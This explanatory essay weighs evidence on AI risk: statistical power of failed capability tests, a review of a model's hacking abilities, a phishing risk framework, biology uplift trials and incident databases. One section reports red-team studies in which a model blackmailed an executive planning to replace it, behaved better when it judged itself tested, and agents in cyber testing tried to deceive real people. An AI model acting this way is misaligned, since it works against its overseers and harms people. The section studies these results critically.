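When testers fail to find an ability, how much that should reassure us depends on how likely they were to find it if it existed. Suppose we think there is a 50 per cent chance that Model X can carry out some attack. A failed test lowers that estimate to about 29 per cent if the testers would detect a real ability 60 per cent of the time, and to about 5 per cent if they would detect it 95 per cent of the time. Reports of failed tests should therefore state how hard the testers tried and give evidence that their methods work, for example by showing that they could draw out the same ability in a model known to have it.

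### Finding flaws and exploiting them

To break into a computer system, an attacker usually has to at least find a weakness in its software and write an exploit, which uses the weakness to do something the software's owner did not allow. Anthropic claimed large improvements in both skills when it announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and it restricted access to the model because of them. Epoch AI checked the two claims separately against the public evidence.

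For exploits, Epoch combined the hacking tests into a single index and compared Mythos Preview with the trend since early 2025. The model was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90 per cent interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some sceptics had found little difference between the two models, but they relied partly on results from an early version of Mythos Preview and on tests where both models scored close to the maximum.

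The evidence on finding flaws was weaker. No public test was still hard enough to separate the best models, so Epoch counted the serious flaws that 21 large organisations had recorded. The count was 142 per cent above its 2025 baseline in April and 262 per cent above it in May. The increase may reflect more searching rather than a better model, because Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million in credits to organisations using the model to secure their software.

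Epoch also considered curl, a heavily audited software library whose maintainers had reportedly already used several AI scanners. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl and raised four false alarms, and curl's lead maintainer saw no sign that it was better than the earlier tools. Epoch takes this as evidence that earlier models were already good at finding flaws. That may be right, but curl may also have had few flaws left to find, in which case the result is weak evidence about less carefully checked software. Similarly, the start-up AISLE claims that small open-weight models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic publicised, but recognising a flaw in a selected piece of code can be much easier than finding it in an entire program.

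Epoch concludes that Mythos Preview was a major advance in writing exploits but that its practical advantage in finding flaws is unclear. It also expects that if such a model were widely available, companies would have to fix flaws much faster to avoid a large rise in successful attacks. The review is more useful for a release decision than a report of a single break-in, because it compares the model with the alternatives. But the index measures ability, so a seven-month lead over the trend does not directly show how many attacks to expect.

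### The six steps, applied to phishing

The marginal-risk framework of Kapoor and colleagues shows what else we would need to know. Consider the claim that AI makes phishing worse. Phishing emails trick people into revealing passwords or other private information, and it is easy to demonstrate that a model can write a convincing one. The six steps look like this, with invented numbers:

1. Describe the threat and the attacker. A criminal gang wants to use Model X to write emails to employees of particular companies. A state intelligence service that already employs fluent writers might gain much less from the model.
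2. Establish the existing risk. The gang already writes 1,000 emails a month by hand.
3. Establish the existing defences. Email filters stop 95 per cent of them, so 50 arrive. If 4 per cent of the recipients fall for the trick, the gang gets two passwords a month.
4. Look for evidence that the model adds to the risk. With Model X the gang sends 10,000 emails of the same quality, of which 500 arrive, and it gets 20 passwords. The model has added 18 a month. If the gang already had an equally good model, Model X would add none.
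5. Ask how easily defenders could respond. If better filters stop 99 per cent of the emails, only 100 arrive and the gang gets four passwords, two more than before it had the model.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions. AI-written emails might be better than the gang's own at getting past filters, or the gang might not have enough people to exploit 20 stolen accounts.

Showing that Model X can write the email provides only part of the evidence needed for the fourth step. Kapoor and colleagues found a similar gap in Hazell's 2023 study of AI-written phishing. The study described the threat but did not cover existing defences, provide evidence of marginal risk or set out its uncertainties. They stress that an incomplete analysis is not necessarily flawed, but it doesn't show on its own that open models have increased the risk.

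Critics object that this sets too high a standard. To measure the added risk from phishing, defenders would have to compare attacks with and without the model, and they may not be able to finish before the model is in use. This is a version of Casper and colleagues' objection to waiting for proof of marginal risk.

The 2024 paper that set out the framework already gave a partial answer. It says the framework is not a complete method for making release decisions and does not cover unforeseen risks. Someone could therefore use the six steps to identify what is missing from a study and still decide to act before filling every gap. The paper also shows that evidence can meet the standard. It found that open models posed a considerable marginal risk for sexual images made without the subject's consent, because people could adapt the models to depict a particular person, and even non-experts could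 then produce the images far more easily than with older editing software.

But that example also supports the critics, because much of the evidence came from incidents that had already harmed people. The framework is a good guide to what a study has shown, but requiring every step to be complete before taking precautions would be a bad rule, especially when deciding whether to publish a model's weights.

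### Staged misbehaviour

Red teams also test whether a model will do something harmful without being asked. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch, Wright and colleagues placed 16 models in simulated companies where they could read and send emails. In one scenario, the emails revealed that an executive planned to replace the model and was having an affair. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96 per cent of runs.

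*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), by Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, criticises research on whether AI models scheme, that is, secretly pursue goals their developers did not intend. It compares this work with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes human language. The ape researchers relied too much on anecdotes, attributed human traits to the animals too readily and lacked a clear theory of what they were testing. The paper warns that research on AI scheming risks repeating these mistakes, and it calls for more rigorous methods, such as proper control conditions.

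The blackmail result was repeated over many runs, so it is stronger evidence than an anecdote, but the scenario was contrived. Lynch and colleagues acknowledge that they deliberately left the models few options besides failing at their goal or causing harm, and that they placed the important facts unusually close together. The 96 per cent figure therefore does not measure how often an ordinary office assistant would blackmail someone.

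The main reply is that a staged test can reveal a dangerous tendency before it hurts anyone, much as a crash test can reveal a weak car door without simulating typical driving. Artificial scenarios might also make models behave better than they otherwise would. When Lynch and colleagues told Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test, it blackmailed the executive in 55 per cent of runs where it wrote that the situation was real, but in only 7 per cent of those where it wrote that it was being tested. Researchers therefore can't assume that a contrived set-up always exaggerates the danger. The result doesn't prove that suspicion of a test caused the restraint, however, since the runs may have differed in other ways.

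In a less scripted exercise, AISI was comparing two cyber ranges, using seven models and 122 runs, and had deliberately given the models internet access. Some agents took routes the testers had not intended. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* quotes AISI as saying some of these routes "involved trying to deceive real people", although nobody had told the agents to deceive anyone.

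This is harder to dismiss than the blackmail scenario, because the testers had not written a story that invited deception, and the people were real. But AISI acknowledges that its design choices partly enabled the behaviour. The tasks were deliberately difficult, and configuration errors sometimes made it look as if no legitimate solution existed when one did. The developers' safeguards against hacking were also off. CyberScoop reports that this was standard in AISI's cyber tests but does not reflect how the public gets access to these models. The exercise shows that models can deceive without being told to, but not how often they would in normal use.

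Testers can better estimate how often a model misbehaves by basing their tests on ordinary work. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI ran a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. If a model misbehaved in none of 54,000 representative tasks, we could be 95 per cent confident that its true rate of misbehaviour was below about one in 18,000. At ten million similar tasks a day, though, a rate just under that limit would mean more than 500 cases daily.

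## What uplift trials show about added danger

An uplift trial uses the design of a productivity trial to measure how much AI improves people's performance at a dangerous skill. Like the estimate that Model X saves two hours a week, its result has a counterfactual and a confidence interval, so it can be compared with the evidence of benefits more directly than any other evidence of harm. The control group usually has internet access, because testers such as Anthropic want to know what AI adds to the most accessible alternative.

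The best-known uplift trials are in biology, where the fear is that AI could help someone make a dangerous virus. In early trials in 2024, OpenAI and the research institute RAND each had people work on written plans for biological attacks, and neither found that AI gave a statistically significant advantage over the internet alone. Those trials are now only of historical interest, because the models are obsolete and a written plan doesn't show whether its author could carry it out.

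### The Active Site laboratory trial

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether people could do the laboratory work. (LLMs, or large language models, are the kind of AI behind chatbots.) Active Site, a research non-profit, ran the trial in Massachusetts between June and August 2025, with help from a METR researcher. The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates. None had more than two weeks of relevant hands-on laboratory experience, though half were studying a biological science. They were randomly assigned to use either AI and the internet (77 people) or the internet only (76 people), and had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks.

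The tasks modelled viral reverse genetics, which means making a virus from its known genetic sequence. The first was a warm-up with pipettes. The three core tasks were keeping human cells alive over several generations, assembling pieces of DNA, and getting cells to produce a harmless virus. The fifth was measuring the amount of RNA in a sample. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and safety training, but no instructions for the experiments. They had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and could try each task as often as they liked.

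The researchers took precautions that staged attacks usually lack. They registered the main outcome before the trial began, and the staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them. The researchers gave all participants four hours of training in using AI before assigning the groups, and blocked AI tools on the control group's devices. The AI group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include those three companies, partly funded the trial and had a representative on the advisory board, but had no authority over the design.

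The main outcome was completion of the three core tasks, which Hong and colleagues call the "core reverse genetics sequence". Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed all three, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). The P value was 0.759, meaning that if AI made no difference, chance would still produce a result at least this favourable to AI about three times in four.

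Secondary accounts disagree about what those nine people achieved. The nine passed three separate exercises but did not take one virus from a genetic sequence to a finished product. The researchers supplied the DNA for the virus-production task, so nobody had to rely on DNA they had made themselves.

Active Site published the success rates for each task.

| Task | AI and internet | Internet only |
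|---|---|---|
| Using pipettes accurately (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Keeping cells alive (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The last row depends on very few people, since two more successes in the AI group would have raised its completion rate to 7.8 per cent and put it ahead.

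Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.42. Under the model, there is a 95 per cent chance that the true multiplier lies between 0.74 and 2.62 (the 95 per cent credible interval), so AI could have had any effect from cutting success by about a quarter to more than doubling it. The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

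Participants' progress through the tasks showed clearer signs that AI helped. Hong and colleagues divided the last four tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on every step except the last one in the DNA task. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner at keeping cells alive. Among the 128 participants who attended at least 35 sessions, 80 per cent of those with AI succeeded at that task, compared with 63 per cent of those without. The difference was significant, but leaving out the other 25 people partly undoes the randomisation, since AI may have affected who stayed.

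Small gains on individual steps can matter a lot when someone has to get every step right. If a procedure has ten steps and novices have an 80 per cent chance at each, about 11 per cent of them will finish. Raising the chance at each step to 85 per cent raises that share to about 20 per cent. But if AI helps with nine steps and novices always fail the tenth, still no one will finish. In the trial, AI did not raise the success rate for assembling DNA, which was one of the hardest tasks.

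### What the trial could detect

The trial's power depends on how large the true difference between the groups is compared with its standard error, which measures how much the difference would typically vary by chance. With n people in each group and success rates of p₁ and p₂, the standard error is:

√[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n]

For an 80 per cent chance of a significant result, the true difference must be about 2.8 standard errors. The usual significance threshold is 1.96 standard errors, and the true difference must exceed it by 0.84 for four trials in five to pass.

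With 76 people in each group and a completion rate of 6.6 per cent without AI, the trial would have had a good chance of detecting an effect only if AI more than tripled that rate, to about 22 per cent. The difference would then be 15.4 percentage points, which is the required 2.8 times the standard error of about 5.5 points. If AI only doubled the rate, to 13.2 per cent, the difference would be about 1.4 standard errors, and the trial would have failed to detect it roughly seven times in ten. Detecting a doubling reliably would have taken about 320 people in each group.

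Hong and colleagues calculated that the trial had 36 per cent power to detect a doubling of the odds of success and 73 per cent power to detect a tripling. Their figures are somewhat higher because they tested only for improvement. The completion rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The trial is therefore good evidence against a very large effect on completion, but it can't rule out a doubling.

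The trial had less statistical power than the researchers had expected. They chose its size on the assumption that 18.8 per cent would succeed without AI and 40.4 per cent with it. Outsiders also overestimated the novices. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports a survey of 77 people taken before the results were known. The median forecast was 12 per cent without AI and 27 per cent with it. The virologists' median forecasts were the furthest off, at 30 and 40 per cent, while "superforecasters", who have a record of accurate predictions, expected 8 and 16 per cent. The groups were small, so this is weak evidence that virologists are worse at such forecasts. The survey does show how little the respondents knew about how novices would perform without AI, since even that success rate surprised most of them.

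### Why written tests give a different answer

Novices gain far more from AI on written tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten had no scientific background and alternated between using AI and using only the internet. The other 47 had technical backgrounds, and each worked under one of the two conditions.

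AI multiplied accuracy by roughly three and a half, from about 5 per cent to over 17 per cent. The paper describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87, but that figure is an odds ratio. The odds are the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one, and they rise faster than accuracy does. The effect is still large, and even the bottom of the interval is well above one.

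Novices with AI also outscored experts on three of the four problem sets with expert scores, though the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. The models often scored higher alone than when novices used them. On one set of molecular biology questions, the best model scored 0.49 alone, while novices using AI averaged 0.25.

The gap between the written and laboratory results probably arises because laboratory work requires skills that are hard to put into words, such as keeping a sample sterile or judging by eye whether cells are healthy. Both groups in the laboratory trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any AI model, perhaps because a video can show techniques that a chatbot mostly describes, such as how to hold a pipette. Newer models cannot explain the gap, because the two studies used many of the same ones, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus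 4.

Novices also struggle to tell when the AI is wrong. In the DNA task, the models often gave incorrect sequences and suggested the wrong materials. People with AI submitted their first requests for materials sooner than the control group, but they were no quicker to request the right ones. A wrong answer loses one mark on a written test, but in a laboratory it can waste days and stop someone from reaching the later steps.

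The laboratory participants may also have used AI badly. Forty per cent of the AI group never uploaded a photograph, although the models could have examined pictures of an unfamiliar machine or a failing cell culture. But people who used AI more were no more likely to succeed at keeping cells alive, so heavier use alone probably wouldn't have improved their results. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with AI came to find it less helpful, while the control group became more convinced that it would have helped them. METR's programmers, by contrast, still believed afterwards that AI had saved them time, although it had slowed them down.

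On one of Zhang and colleagues' tasks, a long virology design problem, novices with AI scored 0.53 and those without it scored 0.58, which is not a meaningful difference. The researchers had given both groups the key scientific paper, and they suspect that this left AI with little to add. That suggests that much of AI's advantage on other tasks came from finding information. But the result is hard to interpret, because some models refused to help with this problem and the researchers accidentally left out part of the participants' instructions.

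The other laboratory evidence is limited. In a 2025 pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, ten employees with no laboratory experience tried to make bacteria produce a small protein, with or without an AI model. The pilot found no significant difference, which is unsurprising with so few participants. It can help researchers plan a larger trial, but it can't show how much AI helps.

### Trials with trained biologists

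The system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's April 2026 report on the model's abilities and risks, describes a trial with biologists who had PhD-level training but no weapons experience. They had 16 hours to write a complete procedure for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Six had only the internet, ten used the older Claude Opus 4.6 model, and twelve used Mythos Preview without its safeguards. Graders checked each procedure for 18 critical failures, any one of which would have made it unworkable.

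The Mythos Preview group wrote significantly better procedures than the control group and averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for the Opus 4.6 group. Anthropic's threshold for a notable result was an average below 1.8. No participant wrote a procedure that would have worked, and Anthropic says even a perfect one would be hard for experts to carry out.

This is evidence of real uplift in planning, but comparisons between such small groups are unreliable. In an earlier trial, biologists using Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 critical failures, fewer than those using the newer Opus 4.6. The older model was not necessarily more helpful, because its users could spread their 16 hours over four days, while the later groups had three. A difference of one failure between two models could reflect the schedule or which biologists happened to take part.

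In a second exercise, ten biologists used Mythos Preview to plan a biological catastrophe. Graders found no plan that was both heavily improved by the model and likely to succeed. The exercise had no control group, so it is closer to a red-team test than an uplift trial.

According to the later system card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic may omit uplift trials for models that don't advance the frontier, when the trials are unlikely to change its risk assessment. For Mythos 5.1, it relied heavily on expert ratings. *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, an outside assessment of Anthropic's evidence on chemical and biological risks, agrees that the model probably can't replace the few specialists able to develop a new weapon. But the review objects that this conclusion may depend on the subjective judgments of fewer than ten experts, and that Anthropic disclosed no independent check of its biological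 and chemical findings. Only three experts rated the model's help with chemical weapons. Two rated it as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist's help, and the third gave it zero.

### Novices or experts

Some critics argue that novices are the wrong people to study. Experts know what to ask and can recognise a bad answer, so they may be able to do something dangerous with AI long before a beginner can. Some past attackers had training. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which tried to make biological weapons in the 1990s, had members with graduate degrees in science, and the FBI attributed the 2001 anthrax letters to an American government biodefence researcher. If trained people benefit first, researchers who test only novices will detect the danger too late.

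The main counterargument is that novices far outnumber trained biologists. Suppose one person in a million would attempt a mass killing with a virus. A country with 100 million untrained adults and 100,000 trained biologists would then have, on average, 100 novices and 0.1 biologists who would make the attempt. The biologists would pose the greater danger only if each had more than 1,000 times a novice's chance of success, which could be true if the novice's chance is close to zero.

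The evidence on who gains most is mixed. Several of the experts who tested Mythos Preview thought it helped most in areas the user knew least about. One of them cautioned that this might be an illusion, because people find it harder to spot errors outside their own field. Anthropic's testing of Mythos 5.1 supports this caution, since users who knew how to challenge the model caught more of its mistakes. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, experts in the relevant specialism mostly gain speed and breadth, while experts in neighbouring fields can use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge.

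People in neighbouring fields may therefore be the most important group to test, because they already have laboratory skills and mainly lack knowledge that AI is good at supplying. Neither the laboratory trials nor Anthropic's planning exercises measured what they could do at the bench. Researchers would have trouble recruiting enough of them, and their skills vary so much that two small groups could differ widely in ability by chance. One solution is for each person to do some tasks with AI and similar ones without it, as the programmers did in METR's experiments, and for researchers to compare each person's two sets of results.

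### Old models, missing safeguards and paid volunteers

Laboratory trials go out of date quickly. Four frontier models came out while Active Site's trial was running, and the results appeared about six months after it ended. The participants had GPT-5 for only the last two weeks or so. Models have improved greatly since then, so the trial should not reassure anyone about a model released today. It still provides a baseline. If a new trial found that 20 per cent of novices with AI could complete the core tasks, researchers would know this was far above what novices managed in 2025, with or without AI.

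Safeguards can distort the results in either direction. Participants in RAND's trial used public versions of the models and sometimes met refusals, which may have hidden what the models could do. Active Site avoided this problem by removing the filters, but its results therefore don't apply directly to the public versions. In Zhang and colleagues' study, 89.6 per cent of participants with AI did not mention any difficulty getting past the safeguards, though some of them may not have asked for anything a safeguard should have blocked. The result is still a reason not to assume that safeguards would have stopped a novice.

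Researchers cannot recruit real attackers. The volunteers in Active Site's trial were paid by the hour and may have given up sooner than someone determined to cause harm. An attacker could also take longer than eight weeks, ask for advice online or work with other people, all of which the trial prevented. But Active Site gave its participants a laboratory and all the materials. An attacker would have to obtain these without attracting attention, and would probably want a virus that is harder to make. Nobody knows how far these differences offset each other, so the trial's completion rate is not an estimate of an attacker's chance of success.

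METR, which helped run the trial, drew lessons from it that answer some of these objections. It argues that such trials cannot keep up with every release, because companies often have only days or weeks between finishing a model and launching it. It proposes running large trials perhaps twice a year and using them to check the quick written tests that developers can repeat for each model. If a model scores high on the written tests but does not help participants succeed in the laboratory, decision-makers can give those scores less weight until the next trial.

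Releasing a model before testing it for uplift works only when the developer can reverse its decision. If a later trial shows that a model behind an API is more dangerous than expected, the company can tighten the safeguards, and a few months of higher risk may be tolerable. An open-weight release can't be reversed, so the evidence has to come first.

According to METR, finding people who could organise the trial was harder than funding it, since a team of four had to work on it for more than a year. The trial cost $1.9 million, less than the estimated $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, a well-known set of written biology questions. METR also wants researchers to start piloting trials with experts now, because those will be harder to design. It advises companies to develop safeguards before a trial shows that they need them, since building reliable ones can take months.

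METR warns that trials can underestimate what people will eventually do with a model, because users need time to learn and other companies need time to build tools around it. Trials are therefore best used alongside other tests. They are particularly useful because they can prove experts wrong about how much a model helps a given group, as this trial did.

### When the same uplift is a benefit

An uplift trial's results don't show whether people will use the skill for good or harm. The novices who managed to keep human cells alive learned a skill that cancer researchers use every day. The harmless virus they tried to make belongs to a family that doctors use to deliver gene therapies. If a university had run the same trial to test whether AI could train laboratory assistants, it would have counted the higher success rate and the six days saved as benefits.

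In June 2026 Anthropic reported an exercise that it counted as evidence of both benefit and harm. Six biologists, each paired with an expert in using AI, had 16 hours to design a way of protecting rice from an imaginary engineered disease. Three of the biologists specialized in plant disease. With Claude Mythos 5, two of the three teams without a specialist produced better plans than all three teams with one. The graders estimated that the plans would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI.

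That would be an enormous gain for anyone protecting crops. It was also the strongest single sign in Anthropic's tests that the model might help a team develop a new biological weapon, because a model that can stand in for a scarce plant specialist might also stand in for a scarce weapons specialist. But the figure is weak evidence of either the benefit or the danger. No team did the work without AI, so 72.5 days is the graders' guess at how long it would have taken. When Anthropic repeated the exercise with Mythos 5.1, the specialists did slightly better, although the graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart.

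Because attackers and scientists get the same uplift, a safeguard that blocks it for one group can also block it for the other. METR notes that filters sometimes refuse legitimate scientific questions, and that these refusals will hinder research more as AI becomes more useful for it. A developer could reduce this harm by giving vetted biologists fuller access. An uplift trial can help estimate how much scientists without that access lose, if someone counts their loss as well as the attackers'.

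### How people read null results

People tend to read a null result differently depending on whether the trial was looking for a benefit or a harm. When a trial finds no significant gain in productivity, supporters of AI say that the participants were inexperienced with the tools, the models were old or the study was too small. People often take a null result for a dangerous skill as reassurance, even though the same objections can apply. In the Active Site trial, the participants were inexperienced with the tools, the models are now old, and the study was too small to detect a doubling.

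METR's own conclusions differ in this way, though it has reasons. It concluded that AI had probably helped the programmers in its second experiment more than the estimates suggested, because many of those who expected the most from AI had not taken part. It took the laboratory result as a sign that the danger was lower than most experts had thought, because they had predicted a large effect and the trial did not find one. METR also said that the laboratory trial might have underestimated the danger.

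Of the 65 forecasters who answered Parry and colleagues' second survey after learning the result, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a major human-caused epidemic, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. A small reduction was reasonable for anyone who had expected AI to more than double the completion rate, but the result gave people who had expected a modest effect no reason to change their estimate.

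We can check for a double standard by imagining that the same numbers measured a benefit. If a company estimated that an AI tutor multiplied laboratory trainees' success rate by 1.42, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62, it would probably call the result promising and seek money for a larger trial. Few people would conclude that the tutor was useless. The same estimate also can't show that AI gives no help to someone with bad intentions.

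A null result is reassuring only if its uncertainty interval excludes effects large enough to matter. The Danish employment study ruled out such effects on pay and hours, but the laboratory trial could not rule out that AI doubles the number of novices who complete the core tasks. Anyone who calls the Danish result inconclusive and the laboratory result reassuring is judging the studies by their subjects rather than their precision.

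## What incident reports show, and the missing exposure figures

Incident reports record real cases where an AI system caused or contributed to harm, unlike trials and red-team tests, which researchers arrange. They cover the real attackers, defences and victims that tests usually leave out. However, they count only the cases someone noticed and wrote about, and they rarely record exposure, meaning how much the system was used.

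### From a news story to a database entry

The two best-known collections of incident reports are the AI Incident Database, which a non-profit runs with human editors, and a monitor from the OECD, an organisation of 38 mostly wealthy countries. The OECD monitor sorts news stories automatically.

Anyone can send the AI Incident Database a news article, court filing or other public document. Under the *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026), an editor then mainly checks that the document describes a specific event, that someone or something was harmed or nearly harmed, and that the harm probably would not have happened in much the same way without the AI. An event that passes and isn't already in the database gets a new incident number.

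The third check requires a counterfactual, but the editor has no control group and often has only press coverage. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues point out in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* that the answer may be unknowable. Even the company that built the system may have incomplete logs, or none.

Many events never reach an editor. Atherton and McGregor warn that the database probably over-represents wealthy countries, prominent companies, spectacular events and English-language news. It also depends on a few enthusiasts. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) found that most submitters had sent in one report, while a handful, mostly current or former editors, had sent hundreds.

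One editor's research can look like a surge in harm. After reading about AI-generated videos around Kosovo's election, the editor Daniel Atherton searched the local press and worked backwards through older stories. At least 15 of the 148 incidents added between May and July 2026 concern Kosovo, which has fewer than two million people. Atherton (2026) warns in *AI Incident Roundup* against treating such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs in a country.

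Editors file all the articles about one event under one incident number, which limits double counting. In Richards and colleagues' data, each incident had between one and 58 reports. Some harm still appears twice, because editors may record both a long campaign and a notable episode within it. Each incident counts once, however many people it affected. The AI Incident Database has one entry for a Taiwanese romance scam that allegedly used voice-changing software to defraud more than 20,000 people, and one for a self-driving bus in Japan that hit a stone wall and injured nobody.

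The OECD's monitor uses a commercial service that processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then label each AI-related group as an incident, a hazard (something that could plausibly lead to harm) or unrelated. Another model compares new entries with old ones to catch duplicates. According to *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the monitor adds articles to an event for only four days, and later articles may form a separate event. A lawsuit filed months after an accident could therefore produce a second entry.

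The OECD does not verify the stories in its incident monitor. The monitor's software labelled one company's layoffs an AI incident while describing the information as "unverified and anonymous". The monitor also lists as hazards Microsoft's lobbying against a ban on Chinese data-centre components and a forecast that Germany will lose 800,000 jobs over 15 years.

In mid-November 2026, the newest entry in the AI Incident Database was number 1,828. The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed about 18,935 incidents and hazards, the latest dated 10 November. The OECD's total is about ten times as large, largely because its software reads far more news and accepts events that have not harmed anyone. That total was about 17,629 when the newest entry was dated 14 September, but about 17,048 when the newest entry was dated 16 September, so some entries apparently disappear.

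A third source, MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), classifies reports from the AI Incident Database instead of collecting its own, so it does not provide an independent count.

### The denominator problem

Even a perfect count of harms would not show how dangerous AI is without the exposure, the denominator of a harm rate. Santoro (2026), in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, considers this the most important unsolved measurement problem in the field. Three quantities together determine how many reports a database receives:

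reports = uses × harms per use × share of harms reported

With 10 million uses, one harm per 100,000 uses and one harm in ten reported, the database would receive 10 reports. It would receive 20 if people used the system twice as much, if the system became twice as dangerous, or if journalists noticed twice as many cases. The first two changes would double the number of victims, but only the second would mean that the system had got worse. The third would reveal more of the harms without changing how many there were.

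The AI Incident Database added 101 incident numbers between August and October 2025 (Atherton, 2025, *AI Incident Roundup*) and 148 between May and July 2026. That 47 per cent rise could come from any of the three causes, or from editors working through a backlog.

The OECD does publish one ratio, incidents and hazards as a share of all AI news, and reports that it has fallen. But the amount of AI news depends on journalists' interest in AI, so a run of stories about AI companies' share prices would lower the ratio without making anyone safer.

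For most uses of AI, nobody has the right denominator for calculating an incident rate. Santoro notes that almost every Fortune 500 company uses software to track job applicants, but nobody knows how many hiring decisions AI influences. For deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio of people), it isn't clear whether to count the files made, the people who see them or the situations in which they could do damage.

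Santoro describes three possible denominators for a rate of harm from AI in healthcare: every output the AI produces, every decision in which a clinician responds to its advice, and every patient encounter in which it is active. Suppose that 12 patients come to harm in a hospital where an AI produces a million outputs, informs 50,000 decisions and is active in 10,000 encounters. The rate is 12 per million outputs, 240 per million decisions or 1,200 per million encounters. A company that reported the first rate would seem 100 times safer than an equally safe rival that reported the third.

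The correct rate still wouldn't show that the AI caused the harm, since some of the 12 patients might have fared just as badly with doctors working alone. Drug regulators face the same problem with reports of side effects.

### Japan's 830 breach reports

Japan's privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission, learns of breaches from companies rather than journalists, because companies must report a breach of personal data within three to five days of discovering it. In the first 16 days of October 2026 it received 830 reports of unauthorised access, compared with fewer than 200 a month from April to June, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) puts the September total at 303. The daily average therefore rose from about 10 in September to 52 in October, which is more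 than seven times the spring rate.

Nippon.com's staff write that many of these breaches "are thought to be" the work of attackers using AI, but they give no count. Several other causes could explain some of the rise.

| Possible explanation | Data that would support it |
|---|---|
| AI lets attackers break in more often | Traces of AI tools in a growing share of investigated attacks |
| Attackers found a new flaw in widely used software | Many break-ins through the same flaw, including by people using ordinary tools |
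| One break-in at a supplier led many customers to file reports | Reports grouped by the original break-in |
| Companies searched harder for intruders | Many break-ins that began months before anyone discovered them |
| Companies reported breaches they would once have kept quiet | More reports of minor breaches, with no rise in the amount of stolen data |
| Companies put more personal data online | A similar rise in the number of systems that attackers can reach |

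The supplier explanation could matter a great deal. On 13 November attackers broke into KARTE, an information distribution service, affecting about 2,200 companies, according to *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026). If each company filed a report, that one attack would produce more reports than the 2,094 the regulator received between April and mid-October.

Warnings from the ruling party may also have prompted companies to check their systems or report what they found. On 12 October, in the middle of the 16 days, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Japan steps up warnings as cyberattacks expose millions of records* that the party was warning of "a state of emergency in cyber space".

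But successful attacks probably increased too, though perhaps by much less than reports did. Monthly reports had been climbing since July, well before that warning. Of the October reports, 22 concerned breaches affecting more than a million people each, which companies would have struggled to keep quiet at any time. A private survey also found that breaches at cloud suppliers themselves rose from fewer than 10 a month before the autumn to 52 in November, and that count doesn't rise just because each supplier has many customers.

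The figures are even less useful for measuring AI's part in the increase. If investigators found AI tools in half of the attacks, they would still have to estimate how many would have happened without them. Decoy computers, which security researchers set up to attract attackers and record what they do, could help. If researchers keep the number of decoys and the monitoring constant, a rise in attacks can't come from greater exposure or better reporting. They could then check whether the rise came mainly from attacks that showed signs of AI.

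The regulator also counted many people more than once in its figure of 260 million affected since April, and its data exclude financial and telecommunications companies.

### Driverless cars, where the miles are known

Santoro treats driverless cars as the exception to the denominator problem, because American companies must report crashes and can count their miles. Waymo analysed more than 270 million miles driven up to June 2026 and found that its cars were involved in 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, as Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026).

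An earlier paper by Waymo's researchers, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), explains how they make the comparison. They divide the cars' crashes by the miles driven with nobody at the wheel. For the human rate, they use police crash records and traffic estimates from the same cities, restricting both to similar vehicles and roads. They raise the number of human injury crashes to allow for those that drivers never report to the police. If this produced a human rate of four injury crashes per million miles, human drivers would have about 1,080 such crashes in 270 million miles, and a reduction of 82 per cent would leave about 194.

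This comparison is much stronger evidence than a list of Waymo accidents, but its human average includes drunk and exhausted drivers, so it doesn't show how Waymo compares with a sober professional in a new car. It also doesn't account for passengers who would otherwise have taken a bus or train, which is usually safer than a car, and it counts crashes regardless of who caused them. Waymo did the analysis itself, though outsiders can check it against the crash reports that companies file with the government.

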